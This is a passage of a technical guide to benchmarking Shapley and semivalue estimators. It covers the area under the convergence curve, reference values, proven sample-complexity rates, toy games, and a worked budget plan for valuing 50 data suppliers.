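Regression MSR with trees has a larger error than KernelSHAP on small samples and a smaller one on larger samples, so which is better depends on the budget. A convergence curve shows this by plotting an estimator's error against the number of evaluations. In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu compared estimators of 18 values on six games, which would have taken 108 plots, so they reduced each curve to a single number, the area under the convergence curve (AUCC).

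### Computing the area

AUCC is the average relative error over K evenly spaced checkpoints of the budget:

AUCC = (1/K) · Σ ‖φ̂_j − φ‖ / ‖φ‖, summed over j = 1 to K.

Here φ̂_j is the estimate at checkpoint j, φ is the vector of true values, and the bars stand for Euclidean length. Li and Yu used 100 checkpoints, spaced 200 evaluations per player apart (up to 20,000) in games with 24 players and 20 apart (up to 2,000) in games with 64 to 256 players. They ran each estimator with 30 random seeds and reported the areas with their standard deviation. A smaller area is better. For scale, an estimate of zero for every player has a relative error of 1.

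Suppose two estimators have these errors at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Estimator B | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

Estimator B has the smaller area, although its final error is four times as large as A's. Its lead of 0.5 at the first checkpoint outweighs the later differences. AUCC can be read as the expected error of someone equally likely to have any of the K budgets. Someone who knows the budget will reach the fifth checkpoint should choose A.

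### The area when the error falls like 1/√T

The error of an average of independent draws falls in proportion to 1/√T. If the final error is e, the error at checkpoint j is then e · √(K/j), and

AUCC = (e/√K) · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√K).

For 100 checkpoints, the sum in brackets is 18.59, so the area is about 1.86 times the final error. The factor is 1.80 for 50 checkpoints and approaches 2 as the number of checkpoints grows.

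If two estimators follow this pattern, the ratio of their areas equals the ratio of their errors at any single budget, so the area adds no information to the comparison. An estimator with half the area of another then needs a quarter of the evaluations for the same accuracy.

Dividing the area by the final error gives a quick check on the shape of a curve that a paper does not print. With five checkpoints, an error that falls as 1/√T gives a ratio of 1.45. Estimator B's ratio is 1.5, and A's is 7.2 because its error falls much faster. A ratio close to 1 means the error has hardly changed, as happens when most of it is bias.

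### Where the curve starts and ends

Early checkpoints contribute much of the area because errors are largest there. When error falls as 1/√T, the first 10 of 100 checkpoints supply 27 percent of the area. In the example, leaving out the first checkpoint changes the areas to 0.225 for A and 0.275 for B, so A ranks ahead of B.

Li and Yu's first checkpoint for 24 players comes after 4,800 evaluations, or 200 per player. Their areas under the error curve therefore don't show how estimators perform with ten evaluations per player, a budget Musco and Witter used to test Leverage SHAP. With so few evaluations, some estimators can't produce a proper estimate, because a regression has more unknowns than data or some of OFA's averages have no samples yet. To capture this weakness, a benchmark has to start earlier and have a rule for what to record when there is no proper estimate.

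Luck also affects the area more at the start of a run. Reweighted estimators occasionally draw a coalition with a very large multiplier, and the effect of that draw on a running average fades in proportion to 1/T. Such a draw at the tenth of 100 checkpoints can add about 20 times as much area as one at the ninetieth, although its effect on the final estimate is the same.

Extending the budget has the opposite effect from starting early. If both errors in the example stay constant for another five checkpoints, the areas become 0.205 for A and 0.25 for B, so A wins even though its error has not fallen any further.

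The area also depends on the maximum budget, so readers can't compare areas from different papers. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* uses 50 checkpoints from 80 to 4,000 evaluations per player. If an estimator's error falls in proportion to 1/√T, its area on the same game would be about 2.2 times as large with these settings as with Li and Yu's settings for 24 players.

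Evenly spaced checkpoints give every additional evaluation the same weight. Doubling the budget from each checkpoint to the next instead gives every doubling the same weight. Using only checkpoints 1, 2 and 4 in the example gives areas of 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B, so B's lead grows.

A method that plans its sample for a known budget has no single error curve. Stopping a long run of EASE early, for example, leaves its pilot sample as too large a share of the evaluations. Rerunning the method from scratch for each checkpoint gives the error that a user with that budget would get, but 100 checkpoints take about 50 times as many evaluations as one full run.

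### Dividing by the length of the true vector

Within one game and one semivalue, the divisor ‖φ‖ is the same for every estimator, so it doesn't change their order. It does affect comparisons and averages across games or semivalues. In the game with three data sets, the true vector has length 22.6 for the Shapley value, 21 for the Banzhaf value and 15.7 for Beta(4,1), so an estimate at distance 3 from the truth has a relative error of 0.13, 0.14 or 0.19. A larger area for Beta(4,1) may reflect only its shorter vector.

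The same thing can happen when a benchmark averages over many explained predictions. The Shapley values of a prediction sum to the difference between that prediction and a baseline prediction. If the difference is small, the vector of Shapley values may be very short and the relative error may be very large. A few such predictions can dominate the average.

Some papers report the square of the relative error. *First-Order Efficiency* uses the relative error for its areas and the square in its plots. A squared relative error of 0.01 is a relative error of 0.1. Squared errors are convenient because, under the 1/√T pattern, the ratio of two estimators' squared errors is also the ratio of the evaluations they need for the same accuracy.

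### Budget per player and total budget

The best estimators have a query complexity proportional to n or n · log n, so the number of evaluations they need per player hardly changes with the number of players. Plotting the error against evaluations per player therefore puts games of different sizes on a similar scale. But the total number of evaluations the user must run still grows with the number of players. In Li and Yu's experiments, 2,000 evaluations per player are 128,000 in total for 64 players and 512,000 for 256.

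Benchmarks often cut the budget per player in large games. In their Adalina experiments, Li and colleagues allowed 1,000 evaluations per player in games with up to 308 players, 100 in games with 561 and 784 players, and 20 in a game with 3,072. The largest game got 61,440 evaluations in total, fewer than the 81,000 for a game with 81 players. A larger final error in the largest game could come from its size or from its smaller budget per player.

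Comparison is even harder when papers count something other than evaluations. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which studies a variant where some players must join before others, spaces its 100 checkpoints by the number of sampled orders. Each order takes about n evaluations, or fewer if some of the worths are already stored, so the paper also reports the number of distinct evaluations.

### Where the true values come from

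Nobody can compute a relative error without true values, and every way of getting them restricts the games that a benchmark can include.

Enumeration works for any utility function, but only with few players. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, enumerated games with 10 to 20 players. In some of them, the worth of a set of features was the test performance of a random forest trained on those features. With 20 features, that takes 1,048,576 forests. Once all the worths are stored, repeating an estimate takes almost no computation, and Kolpaczki and colleagues averaged over 1,000 runs. However, a large evaluation budget covers much of a small game, which gives methods that never evaluate a coalition twice an advantage that would disappear with 100 players.

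Sum-of-unanimity games have exact values in closed form for any number of players, but the results depend on the games' design. The 40-player games in *First-Order Efficiency* use random groups of 3 to 40 players. A group of 20 affects a coalition's worth only if all 20 are in it, and a random coalition of 30 players contains a given group of 20 about once in 4,600 draws. The larger groups therefore affect the worth only when nearly all players have joined, whereas in training games the last examples to join usually change it little.

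The signs of the weights also matter. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* draws all its weights between 0.5 and 1.5, so no coalition has a negative worth, and this favors unbiased estimators with paired sampling. *First-Order Efficiency* uses both positive and negative weights.

Fast exact algorithms provide true values for larger games. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists such algorithms for linear, tree and nearest-neighbor models. Linear models make poor tests because, if features are independent, feature i always adds its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, whichever features are already present. A single marginal contribution therefore gives the exact answer. Tree models are a harder test, and Li and colleagues used them for their game with 3,072 players, but tree models favor estimators that fit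 trees to the worths. The exact algorithm must also solve the same version of the game as the estimators.

When the players are individual training examples, exact values at large n come mainly from nearest-neighbor models. Lin and colleagues also describe fast rules for neural networks, but these rely on approximations that can bias the values, so they are unsuitable as a reference.

When no exact method exists, researchers can use a much longer run as the reference. For the games with 50 US states, the reference was a run of OFA with 20 times the largest test budget. If OFA's error falls like 1/√T, the reference error is about 4.5 times smaller than the error of an OFA run with the largest test budget. Since the squares of independent errors add up, the reference inflates OFA's measured squared error by only 5 percent. But for an estimator 4.5 times as accurate as OFA, half of the measured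 squared error would come from the reference, so the benchmark would understate the best estimator's lead.

An asymptotic formula, such as the leading term Tamine and colleagues used as their reference, has a similar problem, because even a perfect estimate would differ visibly from it.

### Other measures of accuracy

Each common alternative to AUCC suits a different question:

| Measure | Question | Main drawback |
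|---|---|---|
| AUCC | How accurate is the estimator on average over a range of budgets? | The result depends on the range |
| Error at a fixed budget | How accurate is it with exactly T evaluations? | Another budget can reverse the order |
| Evaluations needed to reach a set error | What does a given accuracy cost? | Some estimators may never reach it |
| Full curve | Where do the estimators change places, and has the error stopped falling? | It takes space, and there is no single winner |
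| Rank correlation | Are the players in the right order? | Tiny differences between players count fully |
| Top-k error | Are the chosen k players really the best? | It ignores the order within the k |

In the example, which estimator is faster depends on the target error. To bring the error down to 0.4, A needs three checkpoints and B needs one. For an error of 0.25, A needs three and B needs four. For 0.1, A needs four, and B doesn't reach it within the budget.

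Kolpaczki and colleagues counted the evaluations needed to find the five best players, stopping when a rule guaranteed, with 99 percent probability, an error of at most 0.0005. On a game with 14 features of census data, which has only 16,384 coalitions, their methods took between about 31,000 and 138,000 evaluations on average. In six of their ten games, every method made more evaluations than there were coalitions, since the count includes repeats. The figures are useful for comparing how efficiently the methods sample, but in those six games, evaluating every coalition once would have given the exact answer with fewer evaluations.

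An estimate with a larger error can still rank the players more accurately. The Shapley values of the three data sets are 19, 10 and 7. The estimate (24, 15, 12) has a relative error of 0.38 but the right order, because adding the same error to every value doesn't change the order. The estimate (19, 7, 10) has a relative error of 0.19 but swaps data sets 2 and 3, so its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 1/3.

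Kolpaczki and colleagues used this fact to design a sampling method. Each round draws one coalition S, with all sizes from 0 to n equally likely, and computes U(S with i) − U(S without i) for every player i. This takes n + 1 evaluations. Since all players get their contributions from nearly the same coalition, their errors tend to move together. The variance of the difference between two players' contributions is

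σ_i² + σ_j² − 2 · (covariance of the two contributions),

so a positive covariance makes it easier to tell which player is better.

The mean squared error of the values doesn't depend on the covariance, and it was nearly the same for the new method as for permutation sampling, both in theory and in the experiments. Yet the new method was much better at finding the top players. KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM were the two best methods on both measures, but which of them came first depended on the measure. An AUCC of relative errors is therefore weak evidence about which estimator to use for picking the most valuable players.

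### Averaging over runs and games

How estimators compare can depend on whether a paper reports the mean or the median error. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* compares estimators on a collection of data sets. At the smallest budget in its table, the mean squared relative error is 0.15 for Leverage SHAP and 0.35 for Regression MSR, but the medians are nearly equal, at 0.0082 and 0.0079. Both means are far above the medians because a few cases have very large errors. The median describes the typical case, but those rare large errors may matter more to someone who will run the estimator only once. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* reports the mean together with the median and quartiles.

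Error bars in different papers can measure different things. Li and Yu report the standard deviation over 30 seeds, which measures how much single runs vary. Tamine and colleagues report the standard error over 30 repetitions, which measures the uncertainty of the average and is about 5.5 times smaller for the same data.

Neither measures how much results vary between games. In the main synthetic tests of *First-Order Efficiency*, all ten runs for each setting use the same game, so their spread comes only from the estimator. A clear lead across all runs therefore applies only to that game, and tests on more games would be needed to show whether it is typical.

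Researchers can also remove differences that are irrelevant to a comparison. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares the rankings that different utility functions produce, and aligns the samples across the functions so that sampling noise isn't mistaken for an effect of the utility. For a similar reason, *First-Order Efficiency* gives EASE the same type of surrogate as each competitor.

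### A checklist for reading a published comparison

1. What counts as one unit of budget? Look for pilot samples, complements and repeated coalitions, and check whether the figure is a total or per player.
2. Does your own budget lie between the first and the last checkpoint? If it doesn't, the area is of little use to you.
3. Do the curves cross? If the paper prints only areas, compare them with the final errors. For 100 checkpoints, a ratio far from 1.86 means that the order may differ at other budgets.
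4. Are the true values exact? If they come from a long run, check that its error is small next to that of the best estimator.
5. Does the source of the true values favor one method, as tree models favor tree surrogates?
6. Is the error squared, and is it a mean or a median?
7. How many different games are there, apart from the number of runs on each?
8. Did every competitor get its best version, including paired sampling or a subtracted constant where these help?
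9. Do you need the values themselves, or only their order or the top few players? For the order, look for a rank correlation.
10. How much computing time does the method need between evaluations? If your utility function is fast, this may matter more than the number of evaluations.

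## How speed depends on the number of players and the structure of the game

A convergence curve shows results for one game with one number of players. Applying results from a game with 24 players to one with 3,000 requires knowing how the required budget grows with the number of players and whether the two games are similar in ways that affect convergence. Proofs of query complexity address the growth but provide little information about the similarity, because they cover the worst case among all games whose worths lie in a given range.

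### Proven rates

The next table shows how many evaluations are known to be enough for an (ε, δ)-approximation as the number of players n grows. It leaves out constants and treats ε, δ and the range of the worths as fixed. Most of these rates come from the papers that introduced GELS, OFA and Adalina.

| Estimator | Values | Evaluations | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marginal contributions | all | n² · log n | n |
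| Group testing | Shapley | n · (log n)² | n |
| GELS | Banzhaf; Beta(a,b) with a and b above 1 | n · log n | n |
| GELS | Beta(a,b) with a or b equal to 1 | n · (log n)³ | n |
| Wang and Jia's reuse estimator | weighted Banzhaf | n · log n | n |
| OFA-A | Beta(a,b) with a and b at least 1 | n · log n | n² |
| OFA-A | weighted Banzhaf | n^1.5 · log n | n² |
| OFA-S | both of these families | n · log n | n² |
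| Unbiased KernelSHAP, its own law or equal sizes | Shapley | n · log n | n |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, geometric-mean law | Shapley | n | n |
| Simplified AME | weighted Banzhaf | n | n |
| Adalina | both of these families | n | n |

Sample reuse accounts for the largest gap in the table, between n² and n. The logarithmic factors have several causes. For example, GELS multiplies the difference between two averages by a known factor, which is about 2 for the Banzhaf value and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for the Shapley value. The number of draws grows with the square of that factor, or roughly (log n)² for the Shapley value.

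The omitted constants can matter more than the logarithms. In the bounds for OFA and Adalina, the budget depends on a quantity D. For weighted Banzhaf values and many players, the smallest possible D is close to 1/(w(1−w)), which is 4 for w = 0.5 and about 21 for w = 0.05. Reaching the same total error therefore takes about five times the budget at w = 0.05. This difference is relevant in practice because Li and Yu's earlier experiments found w = 0.05 the best choice for detecting wrong labels on most of their data sets.

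The table also doesn't reliably show which estimator is most accurate in practice. Li and Yu found that the complement estimator was the best earlier method for the Shapley value, although nobody had proved a rate for it. Li and colleagues explain that the usual way to prove a rate for a biased estimator is to start from a related unbiased estimator and add a bound on the distance between the two. The biased estimator therefore gets a worse bound, even where its error is smaller.

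### How a logarithm disappeared

The older proofs bound each player's error separately and add up n failure probabilities, so their bounds contain log(2n/δ) instead of log(2/δ). This is wasteful because one player's error slightly above ε/√n counts as a failure even when all the other errors are tiny.

Li and colleagues bound the whole vector at once. Suppose X_1, …, X_T are independent random vectors with the same distribution and mean zero. Their mean squared length is at most σ², and none is longer than B. For ε up to 3σ²/B, the average of the T vectors then satisfies

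P(length of the average ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−Tε² / (4σ²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. The proof, which builds on a 1995 result by Yurinsky, expands even powers of the sum's length into products of inner products between the vectors. Since the vectors are independent and have mean zero, every product in which some vector occurs exactly once averages to zero. An inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the remaining terms can be bounded using only the lengths.

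To apply this to semivalues, take X to be the contribution of one sampled coalition, U(S) · z(S), minus its mean. Under the best sampling law, z(S) has the squared length n · D* for every coalition. If all worths lie between −C and C, σ² is at most n · D* · C², and

(4 · n · D* · C² / ε²) · log(2/δ)

evaluations are enough. The factor n remains because the vector has n entries, each with its own error.

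Replacing log(2n/δ) by log(2/δ) improves the guarantee without changing the estimator or its errors. With δ = 0.05, it reduces the number of utility evaluations needed for the guarantee by a factor of 2.2 for 100 players and 3.2 for 3,072.

The new bound is also better than Chebyshev's inequality when δ is small. For the Shapley value with 100 players, C = 1 and ε = 1, Chebyshev's inequality requires 16,200 evaluations at δ = 0.05, and the vector inequality requires 12,000. At δ = 0.001, they require 812,000 and 24,700. At δ = 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality requires fewer.

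The same method yields bounds for the other two laws used with unbiased KernelSHAP. For KernelSHAP's own law, the example with δ = 0.05 requires 15,100 evaluations. For equal sizes, the published bound is nine times as large, although D is the same for both laws. The difference comes from the equal share of the total gain that this version subtracts for each member. Subtracting it usually makes the remaining worths smaller, but in the worst case it can triple their range, and the bound grows with the square of the range. (The printed constants for both laws are slightly too small, because the proof replaces 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1) by the natural logarithm of n, which is smaller.)

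### A guarantee for 100 players

For the Shapley value, D* is below π² ≈ 9.87 for any number of players. With 100 players, worths between −1 and 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, using this bound in the formula gives about 14,600 evaluations. The exact D* for 100 players is 8.1, which gives the 12,000 above.

The guarantee is almost useless for ranking the players, even though it takes only 120 to 146 evaluations per player. The Shapley values sum to U(all players) − U(∅), which is at most 2 here, so the average over the 100 players is at most 0.02. If every player has the value 0.02, the true vector has length 0.2. An estimate of zero for every player is then at distance 0.2 from the true vector and meets the requirement without any evaluations.

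If the total error is at most ε, the error in the difference between two players' values is at most √2 · ε. With ε = 1, the order of two players is guaranteed to be correct only if their values differ by more than 1.41. Guaranteeing the order of two players whose values differ by 0.01 would take ε = 0.007 and about 240 million evaluations.

These numbers apply to games whose worths jump between −1 and 1 in the least favorable way, so they are not forecasts. They are useful for showing how the requirement changes with n, ε and the range of the worths.

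### Slower in what sense?

Whether estimation gets harder with more players depends on which error stays the same. The formula gives three answers for the Shapley value, with C = 1 and δ = 0.05:

| Accuracy required | 100 players | 1,000 players | 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error of 1 | 12,000 | 137,000 | 1.43 million |
| Typical error of 0.1 per player | 12,000 | 13,700 | 14,300 |
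| Relative error of 10%, if every value is 1/n | 120 million | 13.7 billion | 1.43 trillion |

For a fixed total error, the budget grows in proportion to n, apart from the slow rise of D* toward π², so the budget per player hardly changes.

A root-mean-square error of η per player corresponds to a total error of ε = η · √n. The factor n in ε² then cancels the n in the formula. The number of evaluations required stays below 14,600 however many players there are, because every evaluation updates the estimates for all of them. With 10,000 players, this is less than two evaluations per player.

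Relative error behaves differently because the values may shrink as n grows. When a total gain of 1 is spread evenly over n players, each value is 1/n and the true vector has length 1/√n. To keep the relative error at 10 percent, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound grows like n². This case matters for benchmarks because the AUCC is an average of relative errors. No bound on relative error can hold for all games with a fixed range, because the true vector can be arbitrarily short.

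The actual error often grows more slowly than the bound suggests. For an unbiased estimator with the best law, the squared relative error is roughly

n · D* · R / (T · ‖φ‖²),

where R is the mean square of whatever remains of the worths after the estimator has subtracted a constant, a surrogate or an average. The bound replaces R by C². If R stays the same while the values shrink like 1/n, the budget really does grow like n². If R also shrinks like 1/n, the budget grows only like n.

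### A game in which every player adds the same

Suppose there are 100 players and U(S) = |S|/100. Each player always adds 0.01, so every semivalue of every player is 0.01, and the vector of true values has Euclidean length 0.1. Even in this simple game, 10,000 evaluations are too few for some estimators to be accurate.

The simplified AME, the plain unbiased estimator of the Banzhaf value, draws coalitions uniformly. For each coalition S, it records 2 · U(S) for members and −2 · U(S) for non-members, then averages each player's numbers over all draws. A typical coalition has about 50 members and is worth about 0.5, so each recorded number is about 1 or about −1. The average of 10,000 such numbers has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is as large as the value being estimated, so the relative error is about 100 percent.

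Subtracting 0.5 from every worth reduces the relative error to about 10 percent. The worths have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.5, so the subtraction shrinks the credits to about 0.1 in size and lowers the standard deviation of the average to 0.001.

One random order is better still. It evaluates 101 coalitions, and each player's contribution is exactly 0.01.

The next table compares these methods with two others, and repeats the calculation for 1,000 players with U(S) = |S|/1,000:

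| Method for the Banzhaf value | 100 players | 1,000 players | Budget for 10% error grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unbiased sampling | 100% | 1,000% | n² |
| Complementary pairs | 14% | 45% | n |
| Subtracting 0.5 | 10% | 32% | n |
| Wang and Jia's reuse estimator | 10% | 32% | n |
| One random order | 0 | 0 | n |

All rows except the last use 10,000 evaluations. Wang and Jia's estimator does as well as subtracting 0.5 and doesn't require choosing a constant. Pairing also removes the constant but has only half as many independent draws.

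The n² growth for plain sampling comes from the estimator itself, not from a loose bound. Reaching a 10 percent error takes about a million evaluations with 100 players and about 100 million with 1,000. After the subtraction, 10,000 and 100,000 evaluations are enough, respectively.

Subtracting a constant helps much less when the target is the Shapley value. The geometric-mean law draws coalitions of all sizes, small and large ones most often, so the worths vary from 0.01 to 0.99. Their variance is 0.11, compared with 0.0025 under uniform sampling of coalitions. With 10,000 evaluations, the relative error is about 170 percent for plain sampling and still 95 percent after subtracting the best constant. Subtracting 0.01 for each coalition member, as unbiased KernelSHAP often does, removes the error entirely.

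### A game in which one random order is nearly useless

The additive game makes methods that use marginal contributions look better than they generally are. Now let a coalition be worth 1 if it has more than 50 of the 100 players and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each player's Shapley value is again 0.01. In any order, the 51st player to join adds 1 and all the others add nothing.

A single order gives one of the 100 players a value of 1 and the rest 0. After k orders, the root-mean-square relative error is √(99/k). A hundred orders take 9,902 evaluations and leave an error of about 100 percent. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes 9,900 orders, or nearly a million evaluations. For a fixed relative error, the number of evaluations grows like n², where n is the number of players.

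In both games, a coalition's worth depends only on its size, so methods that average separately for each size, such as OFA and Stratified SVARM, give exact values once every average has at least one sample. With 10,000 evaluations, one or two of the 19,400 averages that OFA-A keeps for the middle sizes typically get no sample and stay at zero, so the affected player's estimate can be off by as much as the value itself.

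Neither game is realistic, but real games have some features of both. If players mostly add their own amounts, marginal contributions vary little, so permutation sampling or a linear surrogate works well. If a coalition's worth jumps at some threshold, marginal contributions are usually zero and occasionally large, so comparing average worths works better. Knowing which kind of game one has can therefore matter more than a factor of log n.

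### OFA's experiments with 24 to 256 players

In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu used six games. In three of them, the players were 24 training examples from FMNIST (images of clothing), MNIST (handwritten digits) or iris (measurements of flowers), and a coalition's worth was the cross-entropy loss of a model trained on it. The other three were sum-of-unanimity games with 64, 128 and 256 players.

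The first comparison was between OFA-A and other methods that draw one sample and use it for all values, namely permutation sampling, the weighted sampling lift, SHAP-IQ and size-by-size averages of marginal contributions. OFA-A had the lowest AUCC overall on each of the 18 values, including the weighted Banzhaf values, for which its theoretical rate is only n^1.5 · log n. The other methods also have weaknesses, since each either multiplies worths by large factors or uses each evaluation for only one or two players.

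The second comparison added specialized methods, such as KernelSHAP, GELS, group testing, the complement estimator, AME and Wang and Jia's reuse estimator. OFA-S, whose sampling distribution depends on the value being estimated, beat OFA-A, as expected from its smaller D. It also beat every other method on all three training games. On the sum-of-unanimity games, it was the best for the Shapley value but not for all the other values.

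Li and Yu point out that the sum-of-unanimity games have much more structure than training games. Each consists of n² random sets with weights, so n² evaluations would determine the exact values, whereas a training game needs all 2^n. At 2,000 evaluations per player, the total budget was about 31 times n² for 64 players and 8 times n² for 256. None of the tested methods searches for the sets, so none benefits from this structure.

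These experiments don't show how OFA's lead depends on the number of players. All the games with 24 players are training games, and all the larger ones are sums of unanimity games. The larger games also have a tenth of the budget per player. OFA-S loses first place in the larger games, which could be because of the number of players, the type of game or the smaller budget. Testing sum-of-unanimity games with 24 players would separate the effect of the number of players from that of the type of game.

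### Adalina's experiments with 32 to 3,072 players

Li and colleagues tested Adalina on twelve larger games from a single family. Each game is used to explain one prediction of a boosted decision-tree model, trained for ten rounds with a maximum tree depth of 10 to 40. The players are the input features, and an exact algorithm for trees computes the true values. Every result is an average over ten runs.

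A larger error in the largest game could come from its size or from its smaller budget per player, as noted earlier. To separate the two for the Shapley value, one can calculate how large the root-mean-square error of plain unbiased sampling can be in the worst case. The last column of the next table gives it as a multiple of the largest absolute worth:

| Players | Games | Evaluations per player | Total evaluations | Worst-case error |
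|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 81 | 8 | 1,000 | 32,000 to 81,000 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| 308 | 1 | 1,000 | 308,000 | 0.09 |
| 561 | 1 | 100 | 56,100 | 0.30 |
| 784 | 1 | 100 | 78,400 | 0.30 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 20 | 61,440 | 0.69 |

The worst-case error depends almost entirely on the budget per player. It barely changes between 81 and 308 players. Nearly all of the rise at 3,072 players comes from having 20 evaluations per player instead of 1,000, so a large error in that game would not be evidence that the method performs poorly with many players.

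Adalina performed consistently well on the weighted Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values, except on the Shapley value itself, where unbiased KernelSHAP sometimes did much better. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts an amount for each member of a coalition, which can reduce the error greatly. In the additive game, subtracting the best constant leaves an error of 95 percent, while subtracting the right amount per member leaves none. Many of the tree games plausibly also have a trend with coalition size, because predictions often move gradually from the baseline to the full prediction as more features become known.

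Adalina-All, the variant whose guarantee also covers values such as Beta(4,1), gave nearly the same estimates in these games.

Li and colleagues compared only methods that store a number of values proportional to n, which excludes OFA, KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and Stratified SVARM. This restriction makes sense for 100,000 players, but the largest game they tested has 3,072, for which KernelSHAP's matrix takes about 75 megabytes. They also left out tree surrogates, which would probably do very well on games that come from trees. The results therefore don't show that Adalina is the best available choice for someone with a few hundred players and a few hundred evaluations per player.

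### A game that reverses the ranking of sampling laws

The geometric-mean law has the best bound for unbiased KernelSHAP, but it does worse than equal sizes by a factor of √n in a game that Chen and colleagues constructed. Li and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed range, because the worths in that game grow with n.

The reply is correct about the bound, but a bound for the worst game in a class doesn't determine which law is better for a particular game in that class, whether or not the worths grow. Dividing every worth by n would bring the game into a fixed range, but it would also divide the errors under both laws by n, so their ratio would stay the same.

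The formula for the mean squared error shows where each law is weak. Let V_s be the mean square of the worths of size s, after any subtraction. The mean squared error is then, to a close approximation, a weighted sum of the V_s divided by T. The weight of V_s is n/(q_s · s(n−s)). With 100 players, the weights are:

| Sampling law | Size 1 or 99 | Size 10 or 90 | Size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's own | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
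| All sizes equally often | 100 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean | 28.6 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

If V_s is the same for all sizes, the geometric-mean law has the lowest total. If only middle-sized coalitions have large worths, sampling each size with equal probability is better. If only the smallest and largest coalitions have large worths, KernelSHAP's law is better.

The geometric-mean law has at most about π/2 ≈ 1.6 times the mean squared error of the law that makes every size equally likely. This bound holds for any game, provided both estimators subtract the same function. A gap of √n between these two laws is therefore possible only if the estimators subtract different functions or the error is measured differently. Compared with KernelSHAP's own law, the geometric-mean law's disadvantage grows with the number of players, roughly like √n/log n. When only sizes 1 and n − 1 matter, the disadvantage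 is a factor of 2.8 for 100 players and 16 for 10,000.

In experiments with regression-based estimators, Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP outperformed KernelSHAP by the most when there were few evaluations per player and when the worths were noisy. Leverage SHAP draws all coalition sizes equally often, but it also samples coalitions in pairs and without repeats, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of drawing sizes equally often.

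Anyone with a budget well above 2n evaluations can avoid the worst of these reversals by evaluating every coalition of size 1 or n − 1 once, as OFA does. With 100 players, that takes 200 evaluations. The sampling law then needs to cover only sizes 2 to 98, where the weight of the geometric-mean law is at most about 20 instead of 28.6.

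## Running an estimate and judging whether it is good enough

Suppose a buyer gets training data from 50 suppliers. The worth U(S) is the share of the variation in test data explained by a model trained on data from the suppliers in S. It is 0 with no data and 0.9 with all of it. The buyer wants Shapley values to divide a payment, and Banzhaf values as a second ranking that is less sensitive to training noise. Each training run takes about a minute, and the buyer is limited to 5,000 runs, or about three and a half days of computing.

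Nobody knows the true values, so any evidence about accuracy has to come from the same 5,000 evaluations.

### Choosing the estimator

With 50 players there are about 10^15 coalitions, and this model has no fast exact algorithm. Memory is not a constraint, since even OFA, which keeps a separate average for each player and coalition size, stores only 4,700 numbers.

OddSHAP or ShapleyOG would be a natural choice if the buyer wanted only Shapley values, given their results on games of similar size, but neither targets the other value. OFA estimates both values from one sample, but small batches don't provide enough draws to fill all its averages. The remaining option is a surrogate with a correction for its errors, which can also estimate both values from the same coalitions.

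Model performance usually rises quickly with the first few data sets and then levels off, so coalition size should explain much of a coalition's worth. The compact surrogate from *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* suits this shape because its two terms for coalition size are log(1 + |S|) and (|S|/n)². If the buyer expected strong interactions between particular suppliers, a tree surrogate would probably be a better choice.

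The two semivalues need different coalition sizes. A simple compromise is to toss a coin before each draw, and use OFA-A's sampling law on heads and draw uniformly from all coalitions on tails. The next table shows the resulting D, to which the required budget is proportional, when the buyer evaluates all coalitions of sizes 0, 1, 49 and 50 separately:

| Sampling law | D for Shapley | D for Banzhaf |
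|---|---|---|
| OFA-A's law | 6.0 | 19.3 |
| All coalitions equally often | 20 billion | 4.0 |
| Half of each | 9.4 | 6.3 |

Splitting the budget evenly between two separate samples, each drawn from the best distribution for its value, would double the variance of both estimates compared with giving each the whole budget. Sampling from the mixture raises the variance by only 58 percent.

### Spending the pilot

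The buyer first evaluates the 102 coalitions of sizes 0, 1, 49 and 50, then 449 complementary pairs drawn from the mixed law. These 1,000 evaluations use 20 percent of the budget. EASE uses the same share, and its accuracy was similar for shares from 10 to 40 percent.

The 898 random coalitions are enough to fit the surrogate's 53 terms, with about 17 evaluations per term. A surrogate with a separate term for each player and size would have about 2,500 terms, more than the pilot has coalitions. To test the surrogate's predictions, the buyer fits it to four fifths of the pairs and measures its errors on the rest. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and about the same for all sizes.

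This gives a forecast before the buyer spends the other 4,000 evaluations. The typical error per player should be about

√(D · 0.1² / 4,000),

which is 0.0048 for the Shapley value and 0.0040 for the Banzhaf value. The average Shapley value is 0.9/50 = 0.018, so the typical error is about a quarter of an average value. That is probably enough to identify the most valuable suppliers but not to order those in the middle. Halving the error would take 16,000 evaluations. A buyer who needs that should find the money, find a better surrogate or ask an easier question now, not after the main run.

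The pilot also shows whether to keep drawing complementary pairs. For each pair, the buyer multiplies the surrogate's error on the coalition by its error on the complement. If the average product is clearly negative, independent coalitions are better. Pairing can increase the variance of the estimated Shapley values, even though *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proves that, for every game, it never increases the variance of the player-by-player sums used in unbiased KernelSHAP. The Shapley values depend on differences between those sums, and the variance of a difference can rise.

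### Ten batches and their standard errors

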